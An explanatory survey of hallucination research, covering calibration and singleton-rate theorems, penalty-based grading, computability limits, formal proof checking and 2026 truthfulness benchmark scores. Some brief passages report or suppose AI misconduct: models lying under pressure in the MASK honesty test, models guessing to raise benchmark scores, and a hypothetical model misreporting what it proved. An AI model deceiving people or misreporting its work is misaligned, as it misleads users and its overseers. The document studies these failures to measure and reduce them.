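If one statement is removed at random from the training text, the remaining text lacks that statement only if it appeared exactly once. The removed statement came from the same source as the others, so it can stand in for a new one. The chance that a new statement is missing from the text is therefore about the same as the share of statements that appear once.

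After $n$ draws, a statement with probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected missing mass and $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ to the expected share seen once. Summed over all statements, these differ by at most $1/n$. For example, if a source has a million equally likely statements and the training text contains a million draws, about 37% of the draws are statements that appear once, and the missing mass is also about 37%. Bounds that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz published in 2003 imply that, with a million draws from any source, the share seen once is within 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass with 99% probability.

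### Calibrated models and missing facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connects missing mass to false statements through a version of calibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if, across all the statements to which it gives the same probability, the source's average probability for a statement equals the model's. A model that only repeats its training text is not calibrated, because it never produces the missing statements and the source sometimes does.

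A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements at least roughly the missing mass. If it can't tell which of them are true, and falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The theorem makes this precise under four assumptions:

- The source never changes. Each document is an independent draw containing at most one statement of the relevant kind, and the model writes without a prompt.
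- A "fact" is any statement that the source could produce. Every other plausible statement counts as a hallucination.
- There are far more hallucinations than facts.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact, and has the same expected probability in the source.

Then, for any training method, with 99% probability,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

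The second assumption gives "hallucination" an unusual meaning. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the example of a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia. Everything in Wikipedia, including its mistakes, then counts as a fact, and a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala made this assumption to keep the notation simple, and their argument also works with a separate definition of truth.

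The fourth assumption matters more. It fits arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. If half of the lunch posts in the training text describe meals mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunch posts it writes. But the assumption is false for arithmetic. A model that has learned to compare numbers can correctly output that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair, so the theorem does not imply that it will get such statements wrong. Nor does it imply errors about facts that the text repeats often.

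Birthdays fall between these cases. They are arbitrary, but each has only 364 wrong alternatives, so the third term of the formula is about 82 percentage points and the guarantee is nearly useless. Lunches, by contrast, have far more possible combinations of person, food, place and day. A later theorem gives a much more useful guarantee for birthdays.

### From writing text to judging it

That theorem comes from Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper, which *Nature* published in revised form as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They show that if a model fits its training text well, it can't write valid text more reliably than it can recognise valid text.

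Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the source and the other half are errors drawn from $E$ with equal probability. Any language model can take this quiz. We count its answer as "valid" if it gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, and as "error" otherwise. For every model, and any source that never produces errors,

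$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of quiz items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $|V|/|E|$ compares the number of valid texts with the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration at a single point. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$, and add up their probabilities, first according to the model and then according to the source. The difference between the two totals is $\delta$.

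The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. If the model classifies an error as valid, it generates that error with probability above $1/|E|$, while the quiz draws it with probability $1/(2|E|)$. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

The other kind of mistake is classifying a valid text as an error, which happens when the model gives it a probability of $1/|E|$ or less. The source produces these texts twice as often as the quiz contains them. The total probability that the model gives to all texts at or below this threshold must match the source's total for the same texts to within $\delta$. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's total, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|E|$, so the rest goes to errors.

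A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, if we count that reply as valid. The inequality still holds, because such a model gives all its probability to a reply that the source rarely produces, which makes $\delta$ large. Training a base model pushes $\delta$ down. If the model's total probability for the texts above the threshold is too low or too high, multiplying their probabilities by a suitable common factor and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1 would reduce the loss. $\delta$ equals the rate at which the loss changes as that factor moves away from 1. So if the network can make this adjustment and training has reached a minimum, $\delta$ is zero.

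A $\delta$ of zero requires much less than full calibration. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero.

The inequality implies that anything that makes a model misjudge text also makes it write errors. One cause is a network whose design doesn't suit the task. An n-gram model that sees only the previous two words can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If sentences about men and women are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it trains on.

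In another example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three. Language models receive words in pieces, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D.

### Birthdays that appear once

For birthdays, the cause is that the text lacks the answer. In Kalai and colleagues' model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other questions. The training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes "I don't know", and both count as valid. The *singleton rate*, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. Whatever the training method, with 99% probability,

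$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, resembles that of the no-free-lunch theorem. The model is expected to do no better than a coin toss on quiz questions whose answers never appear in the text. The share of such questions in the quiz depends on the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

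Suppose 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear once. With 364 wrong dates, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. The third depends on the amount of text. The paper also describes an efficient method with $\delta = 0$ whose error rate has an upper limit, again with 99% probability:

| Training examples | Third term, in percentage points | Lowest possible error rate, before subtracting $\delta$ | Upper limit for the efficient method |
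|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | no guarantee | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% | 20.1% |

As the amount of text grows, the upper and lower limits both approach 20%. The paper's rule of thumb that a base model will get at least 20% wrong in this case is therefore nearly right for very large collections of text but too strong for small ones.

The 20% is also a share of training examples rather than of people. If a text mentions Einstein's birthday 1,000 times and 1,000 other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 50%, although 1,000 of the 1,001 people are singletons. Common questions likewise count more toward the error rate than rare ones.

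Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A base model learns from such text how often writers give that reply to a question, and this frequency is unrelated to whether the model's own training text contains the answer. The efficient method in the table gives that reply exactly as often as the source does, and otherwise picks a random date for any birthday it hasn't seen.

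Models rarely get national capitals wrong, which is consistent with the theory because capitals have a singleton rate near zero. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

### Giving up calibration

Both theorems subtract a term for miscalibration, so they may allow a badly calibrated model to avoid errors. Das and Srivastava show that such a model can do so only if it stops saying anything new. They define a model's *innovation rate* as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training text.

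The proof uses two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that facts are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, but it does not use calibration. Suppose there are at most $K$ facts and $|U|$ unseen statements. If a model gives an unseen statement positive probability, that statement is a fact with probability at most $K/|U|$. Therefore, with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$, the model has a nonzero chance of hallucinating.

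By a similar argument, if at most one unseen statement in 100,000 is a fact, then with 99% probability at least 99.9% of the model's new statements are false. A model that says something new 5% of the time would therefore state a falsehood almost 5% of the time. More training text doesn't weaken this bound, although it may reduce how often the model says something new.

Innovation can also produce truths, such as a correct sum that appears nowhere in the training text or a correct conclusion from two facts in different documents. The theorem doesn't apply to these, because it assumes that nothing in the text helps to separate unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. It shows only that a model can't safely invent facts about which it has no evidence, whether or not it is calibrated.

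Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews and generated new sentences. They and four language models judged whether each sentence could be a review. The share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But the experiment tested whether the sentences made sense as reviews, not whether they were true, and such simple models produce a lot of nonsense. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the same pattern holds for modern language models, and add that feedback on a model's answers might reduce hallucination without reducing innovation.

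### When memory runs short

Invented books and articles are a well-known kind of hallucination. Missing mass doesn't explain them well, because most titles appear several times, on authors' personal pages, in catalogues and in other people's references. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) offers an explanation that applies even when the training text contains every fact.

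In one theoretical setting, a model has to recognise a limited list of facts among a vast number of plausible claims. The facts have no pattern, like telephone numbers, and any claim not on the list counts as false. With unlimited memory, the model could store the list and make no mistakes.

With less memory, it could store a short code computed from each fact. To check a claim, it would compute the claim's code and look for a match. Every fact would match, but so would some false claims, by coincidence. If the model must recognise every fact and may accept a share $q$ of false claims, the minimum memory is about

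$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q} \text{ bits per fact.}$$

Ten bits per fact reduce $q$ to about one in 1,000, and 20 bits reduce it to about one in a million. Suppose 10,000 of the $10^{13}$ possible 13-digit numbers are genuine customer numbers. With 20 bits for each genuine number, the model would still accept about 9.5 million false numbers, or roughly 950 for every genuine one.

Guo and Li prove that, under the usual logarithmic loss, a model with too little memory makes the best use of it by giving all facts the same high confidence. It gives most false claims a confidence of zero, and the rest exactly the same confidence as the facts. Any cut-off that accepts the facts therefore also accepts those falsehoods. In a model that uses its memory less well, a stricter cut-off can reject more falsehoods, but only by rejecting more facts too.

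In one experiment, small transformers had to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models gave some false strings as much confidence as the true ones, and they used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error levels. When training put more weight on recognising facts, the models also accepted more false strings. Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, used 14–22% more information than the minimum after further training on 10,000 book or identity numbers.

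Guo and Li argue that this limit matters even for large models, which have room for many facts, because training uses most of their capacity for grammar, reasoning and other patterns that reduce the loss more than rare facts do. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of any commercial chatbot's capacity is used for book titles. Their theorem is also about judging claims, and a model might never write most of the false claims it would accept. The argument does explain why it helps to let a model look things up, since a database can hold the full list.

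### Why errors survive post-training

These results do not make hallucination unavoidable for a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is not inevitable, contrary to a common view that some writers base on computability theory. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated as a model of text, but an assistant does not need to imitate internet text accurately. Post-training can already make a model less calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards.

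Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors partly on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an *abstention*, meaning a reply such as "I don't know". A guess with probability $c$ of being right has an expected score of $c$, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $c$ is above zero. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and state about 997 falsehoods, but it will still outscore a model that abstains every time.

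They found an example in SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini when only correct answers count, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8% and o4-mini −56.2%.

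Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave a little, but might still rate such a reply below a helpful one with factual errors. This kind of grading certainly rewards guessing, but it is less certain how much of today's hallucination it causes, since developers can train for things other than test scores. GPT-5-mini abstains often, which suggests that OpenAI already does this.

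### A penalty that makes abstention pay

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer $-L$. A guess with probability $c$ of being right has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)L,$$

which is positive only if $c$ is above $L/(1+L)$. To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence $t$, we set $L/(1+L) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

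$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. The September 2025 version of the paper mistakenly prints 2 for 75%, but the *Nature* version has the correct figure. The error changes the best choice for a model that is 70% confident. With a penalty of 3, guessing has an expected score of −0.2, so the model should abstain. With a penalty of 2, the expected score is +0.1, so it should guess.

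Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties to the main tests of language models and stating the penalty in each question. A model can then guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't, so it can do well whatever the penalty.

One experiment used SimpleQA to test a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered all four scores. Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 46% to 55% and also improved the other three models' scores.

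Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Outside tests, users rarely state a penalty. The model then has to judge from context that a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry might kill someone.

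## What a system must give up to make no false statements

A language model that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, but nobody would use it. Penalties for wrong answers encourage a model to answer only when it is confident, which makes errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Computability theory shows some of what a system must give up to eliminate them.

### A truth that contradicts every model

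Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that always finishes and gives one answer to each question. A function $f$ gives the only correct answers, and by their definition any other answer is a hallucination, however implausible. Their proof writes the models' answers in a table. Here is a small version with three models and numbers as answers:

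| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **7** | 4 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 7 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 2 | **5** |
| Correct answer, $f$ | 8 | 3 | 6 |

The correct answer to question 1 is one more than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 is one more than model 2's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. The real table is infinite, and each stage of a model's training has its own row. If a program can produce the list of models, another program can compute $f$ by running the model with the same number as the question and adding one to its answer.

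A small change to the construction makes each model wrong infinitely often. Let the correct answer to question 1 differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differ from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, and model 100 is wrong about every question from the hundredth onwards.

A program can list all the models that run in polynomial time, which according to Xu and colleagues include every existing language model. There is therefore a single $f$ that all of these models get wrong on some inputs, although computing $f$ takes more than polynomial time. No program can list exactly those programs that always finish, so the result for models in general is weaker. Each model gets some computable $f$ wrong, but that $f$ may differ from model to model.

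The questions in this proof have no subject matter, and the answer to question 3 is 6 only because model 3 outputs 5. The chemical symbol for gold doesn't depend on what models output, and a model could be wrong about some artificial $f$ without ever being wrong about chemistry. This limits what follows from Xu and colleagues' argument that hallucination is inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it.

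In a more natural example, a model learns an unknown ranking, say of films, from comparisons and must then compare two new films. For any model, some computable ranking puts the new films in the opposite order from the one the model gives. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, the examples don't determine the answers to new cases, and the proof picks the ranking on which the model does worst.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the same argument that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". Its proof that the errors are infinite contains a slip, because a formula meant to pick each model repeatedly picks each one only once. The paper also gives a better argument, based on the halting problem. If a program made only finitely many mistakes about which programs stop, someone could add a table of corrections, and the corrected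 program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So any program that answers every such question gets infinitely many of them wrong.

### Infinitely many errors, almost never

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger result that there is a single truth about which every program that always answers makes infinitely many errors, whatever its design or training. Every program is a finite text, so the programs that always answer can be put on one numbered list. The diagonal argument works on that list even though no program can produce it. However, no program can compute the resulting truth.

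The second theorem seems to contradict the first. For any truth, including the one in the first theorem, enough good training data can bring a program's probability of error as close to zero as anyone likes. The program can do this by memorising its training examples. Any source of questions has some length that its questions almost never exceed, and there are only finitely many questions up to that length. With enough examples, the program has almost certainly seen nearly every question it is likely to be asked. This works even when no program can compute the truth, because the program only looks up answers.

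Both theorems can hold because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A program that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others makes infinitely many errors, but it gives wrong answers to fewer than one in a million of the questions people ask.

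The second theorem assumes that the training answers are correct and that later questions come from the same source as the training questions. For 20-character questions written with 26 letters and a space, its guarantee also needs more training examples than there are possible questions, and there are over $4 \times 10^{28}$ of those. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case unless it assumes something about the truth it is learning.

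They conclude that if a real model hallucinates too often, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the diagonal argument. They are right, because the diagonal argument, unlike the Kalai–Vempala theorem, gives no error rate. But they also suggest that errors with a small enough probability are negligible in practice, as they are in data compression, though they concede that this depends on the field. For example, a wrong drug dose may do harm that is hard to undo, even if it happens rarely, while a corrupted file is usually easy to replace.

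### A table of answers

Neither diagonal argument applies to a program that may decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe one such program, which uses a fixed table of answers and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know".

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they maintain that a model that answers even one question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". This is true because we can choose the world after the model answers. If a calculator outputs 11 for 3 + 8, it is right about addition but hallucinates in a world defined by a function $f$ that gives 12 for that question.

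A program can avoid all error if its designers know enough about the world to build the right table and calculator, but it gives up *coverage*, the set of questions to which it gives a definite answer.

### Questions that an error-free program must leave out

A formal theory *settles* a sentence if its axioms prove or disprove it. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that no program that always finishes can correctly answer every question the theory settles, even if it may reply "I don't know" to all the others. This holds for any consistent formal theory rich enough to describe computations, such as ordinary arithmetic with addition and multiplication.

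An argument like Turing's shows why. Suppose a program F always finishes and never gives a wrong answer. We can use F to write another program, D. Given the text of any program P, D runs F on the question "Does P output 'yes' when given its own text?" If F outputs "yes", D outputs "no". If F outputs "no" or "I don't know", D outputs "yes". Now we give D its own text.

- If F answers "yes", D outputs "no", so F was wrong.
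- If F answers "no", D outputs "yes", so F was wrong.
- F must therefore reply "I don't know", and D outputs "yes".

The correct answer to the question F was given is therefore "yes", and anyone can confirm it by running D. A record of the run is easy to turn into a proof from the axioms, so F abstained on a question whose answer is provable from them.

Another program could search through all proofs until it found one for the sentence or against it. It would answer every settled question correctly, but it would run forever on an unsettled one, and someone waiting for a reply could not tell whether one was coming. So a program can cover all settled questions if it gives up the guarantee of a reply. Imamura also describes harder families of questions for which even giving up that guarantee doesn't help.

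Imamura presents this worst-case result as a consequence of classical theorems. For every settled question, some program can answer it, since a programmer can always add the answer to the table. But that makes a new program, which has a new D and a new gap. The theorem does not imply that the gaps include questions people care about.

For some theories, a program can settle every sentence. Mojżesz Presburger showed around 1930 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is one of them. However, Xu and colleagues cite a proof that the time needed grows at least as fast as $2^{2^{cn}}$ for some constant $c$, where $n$ is the length of the sentence, so a program with a deadline still has to abstain on some long sentences or risk being wrong.

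### Tarski's theorem

All of this assumes that "true" has a definition. In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic defines which sentences of that language are true.

Sentences can have code numbers, just as a computer stores text as numbers. Suppose there were a formula of arithmetic, $\mathrm{True}(n)$, that held for exactly the codes of true sentences. A technique due to Kurt Gödel would then let us write a sentence $L$ for which

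$$L \leftrightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{True}(\text{code of } L).$$

If $L$ is true, the formula holds for its code, so $L$ is false. If $L$ is false, the formula doesn't hold for its code, so $L$ is true. Both cases are contradictory, so no such formula exists. $L$ is a precise version of the puzzle sentence "This sentence is false".

The language of arithmetic can't define which of its own sentences are true, which is a stronger limit than undecidability. No program can decide which programs stop, but arithmetic can still define a program as stopping if it finishes after some number of steps. An engineer who wants to formally specify that "this system outputs only true sentences of arithmetic" therefore needs a stronger language. The language of set theory is strong enough, but it can't define truth for its own sentences either.

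A system can be truthful despite the theorem. The language of arithmetic can define truth for limited classes of sentences, such as those with at most three alternations between "for every" and "there is". It can also define "provable from these axioms". If the axioms are true, a system that outputs only what they prove never states a falsehood, even though the language can't define truth for all its own sentences.

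### Learning to produce valid statements from examples

A system might instead learn what is valid from examples, as language models do. Mark Gold published the oldest theory of this kind in 1967. In this theory, a *language* is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements on some subject. An opponent secretly chooses a language from a known list and reveals its members one by one, in any order that eventually includes every member. The learner sees no invalid strings and gets no feedback. It *identifies* the language if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles on the right one for good.

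Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use an example in which the strings are whole numbers to explain why this usually fails. Each language on the list goes up forever in equal steps. Some have a starting point, as in 3, 7, 11 and so on, and others also go down forever.

Suppose a learner could identify every language on this list. The opponent shows it 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until it guesses "every whole number from 0 up". It must eventually make that guess, because that may be the language. The opponent then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "every whole number from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. If this continues forever, the opponent shows every whole number, positive and negative, so the right guess is "all whole numbers", but the learner guesses wrong infinitely many times.

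Producing new members of the language is much easier, because the learner never has to find out which language the opponent chose. After seeing 3 and 7, it can output 11, 15, 19 and so on, since every language on the list that contains 3 and 7 also contains those numbers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every list of infinite languages, even an infinite list. From some point on, every string their algorithm outputs is valid and hasn't yet appeared among the examples. A learner that always uses the first language on the list that fits the examples can fail. If "all whole numbers" comes first and the real language is the even numbers, no example will rule out the wrong guess, and the learner may output odd numbers forever.

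Their algorithm selects narrower languages. At step $t$ it takes the first $t$ languages on the list and discards those the examples have ruled out. A remaining language is *critical* if every remaining language before it on the list contains it. The algorithm outputs a new string from the last critical language. The real language eventually becomes critical and stays so, because each earlier language that doesn't contain all of it lacks some string the opponent must show, and is ruled out when that string appears. From then on, the last critical language is either the real one or a part of it, so its strings are valid.

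The result needs no assumptions about probability, but it has two weaknesses as a guarantee of truthfulness. First, the errors eventually stop, but neither the algorithm nor an observer can tell when. If the list is finite, the errors always stop within some number of examples fixed in advance, but for an infinite list there may be no such number. Second, the algorithm must be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. No program can do this for the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, so that set can't be on the list.

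### Validity against breadth

A generator can also be valid and nearly worthless. If the language is all positive whole numbers, a generator that outputs only powers of ten never makes a mistake. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an English example in which a generator starts with "this generator is good" and then only ever adds another "very" before the last word. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can behave similarly, because it keeps moving to narrower languages to avoid invalid outputs.

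A generator that avoids errors cannot always cover the whole language. Suppose the examples are the numbers from 0 to 100, and no more will come. To cover all integers, the generator has to output −1 at some point, but that is an error if the language starts at 0. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) proved that for some lists of candidate languages, no algorithm can be guaranteed to produce all the rest of the language once the examples stop. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) found similar limits when the examples are drawn at random from a fixed source.

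Partial breadth is still possible. One way to measure it is to put all the strings in some order, for instance by importance, and calculate the share of the first $n$ strings of the real language that the generator outputs before the examples reveal them. The *lower density* is the largest share that the generator maintains as $n$ grows, apart from shortfalls that shrink towards zero. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) gave an algorithm that guarantees a lower density of 1/8. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised this to 1/2, the most that any deterministic algorithm can guarantee. Even if the generator knows the language, the opponent can always reveal the most important string that nobody has yet produced, so the generator can be first to produce only about half of the strings.

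Generating only half the language is a smaller loss than it seems, because the examples supply the other half. The loss is more serious if the opponent reveals only part of the language. Kleinberg and Wei show that if the examples have a density of one tenth, the generator can guarantee a density of one twentieth but no more. Most of the valid strings may then appear in neither the examples nor the output.

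Cai and colleagues reach the same guarantee of one half with a simpler method. Their algorithm looks further down the list only after keeping the same guess for a long time, and each wait must be longer than the last. While it waits, it outputs the first unused strings of its current guess, so it has already output many strings by the time an example refutes that guess. If the generator may make random choices and the opponent must fix the order of the examples in advance, the best possible guarantee rises to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%.

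These algorithms make only finitely many errors. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) ask what becomes possible if errors may continue forever at a limited rate. A generator that errs at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but its error rate falls to zero. They prove that for some collections of languages, generation is impossible with finitely many errors but possible with an error rate that falls to zero. For every higher rate, there is also a collection for which that rate is the lowest achievable, so for one collection an algorithm can limit errors to 10% of steps but not to 9%. For another, every algorithm has some language and order of examples for which it never produces a valid string.

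This hierarchy exists only for collections of languages too large to put on a numbered list. Every grammar or computer program has a finite description, so the languages they can describe all fit on one list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already works for that list, so the hierarchy gives no reason to expect a minimum error rate for these languages.

### Certifying one answer at a time

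In mathematics, formal proof checking can show that a particular answer is true, which guarantees about the long run cannot. A language model proposes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a *kernel* checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The model may make any number of mistakes, because the system makes a claim only if the kernel accepts the proof. The system therefore gives up making claims about anything it fails to prove.

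The largest test so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far too long for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the files and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

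Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared the copy of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, byte for byte with the official one. This comparison matters because someone who altered the library's definition of a function could prove a different theorem in the same words.

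The certificate could be produced before there was an explanation that people could follow. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was still unfinished on 22 November, when it ran to 265 pages and relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright.

Checkers certify a proof of a formal statement, but a person still has to read the statement to see whether it expresses what was intended. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. In Mathlib's version, if zeta is zero at $s$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. Zeta is also zero at the negative even integers, so without that exception the statement would be false and would have no valid proof. Adding a condition that no number meets would be a more dangerous mistake, because the statement would then be trivially true and every checker would accept a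 proof of a few lines.

There is little room for doubt here. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the formal statement well before the proof existed, specialists in Lean and number theory had checked it carefully, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. The release also proves a more general hypothesis about related functions and supplies its own formal statements for it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these clause by clause and finds that a single "greater than" sign excludes genuine exceptions that "greater than or equal to" would let in. Checking about twenty lines for details like this is still much easier than checking 17 million.

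The certificate doesn't cover what a model writes about its proof in English. A model could write that it had proved a famous conjecture and attach a valid proof of a weaker statement. The kernel would accept the proof even though the English claim was false.

The gap between a formal statement and its ordinary meaning is wider outside mathematics. A hospital could require a proof that its robot's software never recommends more than 0.1 milligrams of a sedative per kilogram of body weight. If a nurse entered a patient's weight in pounds, the proof would still hold, but it would not protect the patient from a dose above that limit.

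## How truthful current models are, and what raises the score

Most of what a care robot reports to a nurse has no formal proof, so people have to measure how often it is false. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues distinguish two properties that could be measured: a system is *truthful* if what it states is true, and *honest* if it states what it believes is true.

Suppose a ward's records wrongly show that a patient took his tablet at noon. A robot that relies on the records and reports that he took it is honest, but its report is false. If it reports that he didn't take it in order to get the nurse to bring another, its report is dishonest but happens to be true. Evans and colleagues favour truthfulness as a public standard, partly because outsiders can check a statement against the facts without finding out what the system believes.

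It isn't obvious that a language model believes anything, so tests of honesty substitute the answer it gives consistently when the prompt provides no reason to prefer another.

### One test of each

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests truthfulness with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero.

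The MASK test, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, measures honesty. One prompt puts the model under pressure to state a falsehood, for example by asking it to play the press officer of a care home that wants to deny a flu outbreak. Other prompts ask neutrally about the same fact. The statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's consistent neutral answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer each time passes, because it is mistaken rather than dishonest. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest.

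### Scores in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the current version of the factual test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with extra safeguards that allow the company to offer it to everyone. The first two columns below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The other two are calculated by subtraction, so they may be off by about a point because of rounding.

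| Computing effort | Correct | Net score | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 10% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% | 9% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Models have therefore probably improved by more than the best score's rise from 13 to 67.

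Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has a rate of about 57%, since for every 100 questions it answers 12 incorrectly and leaves 9 unanswered.

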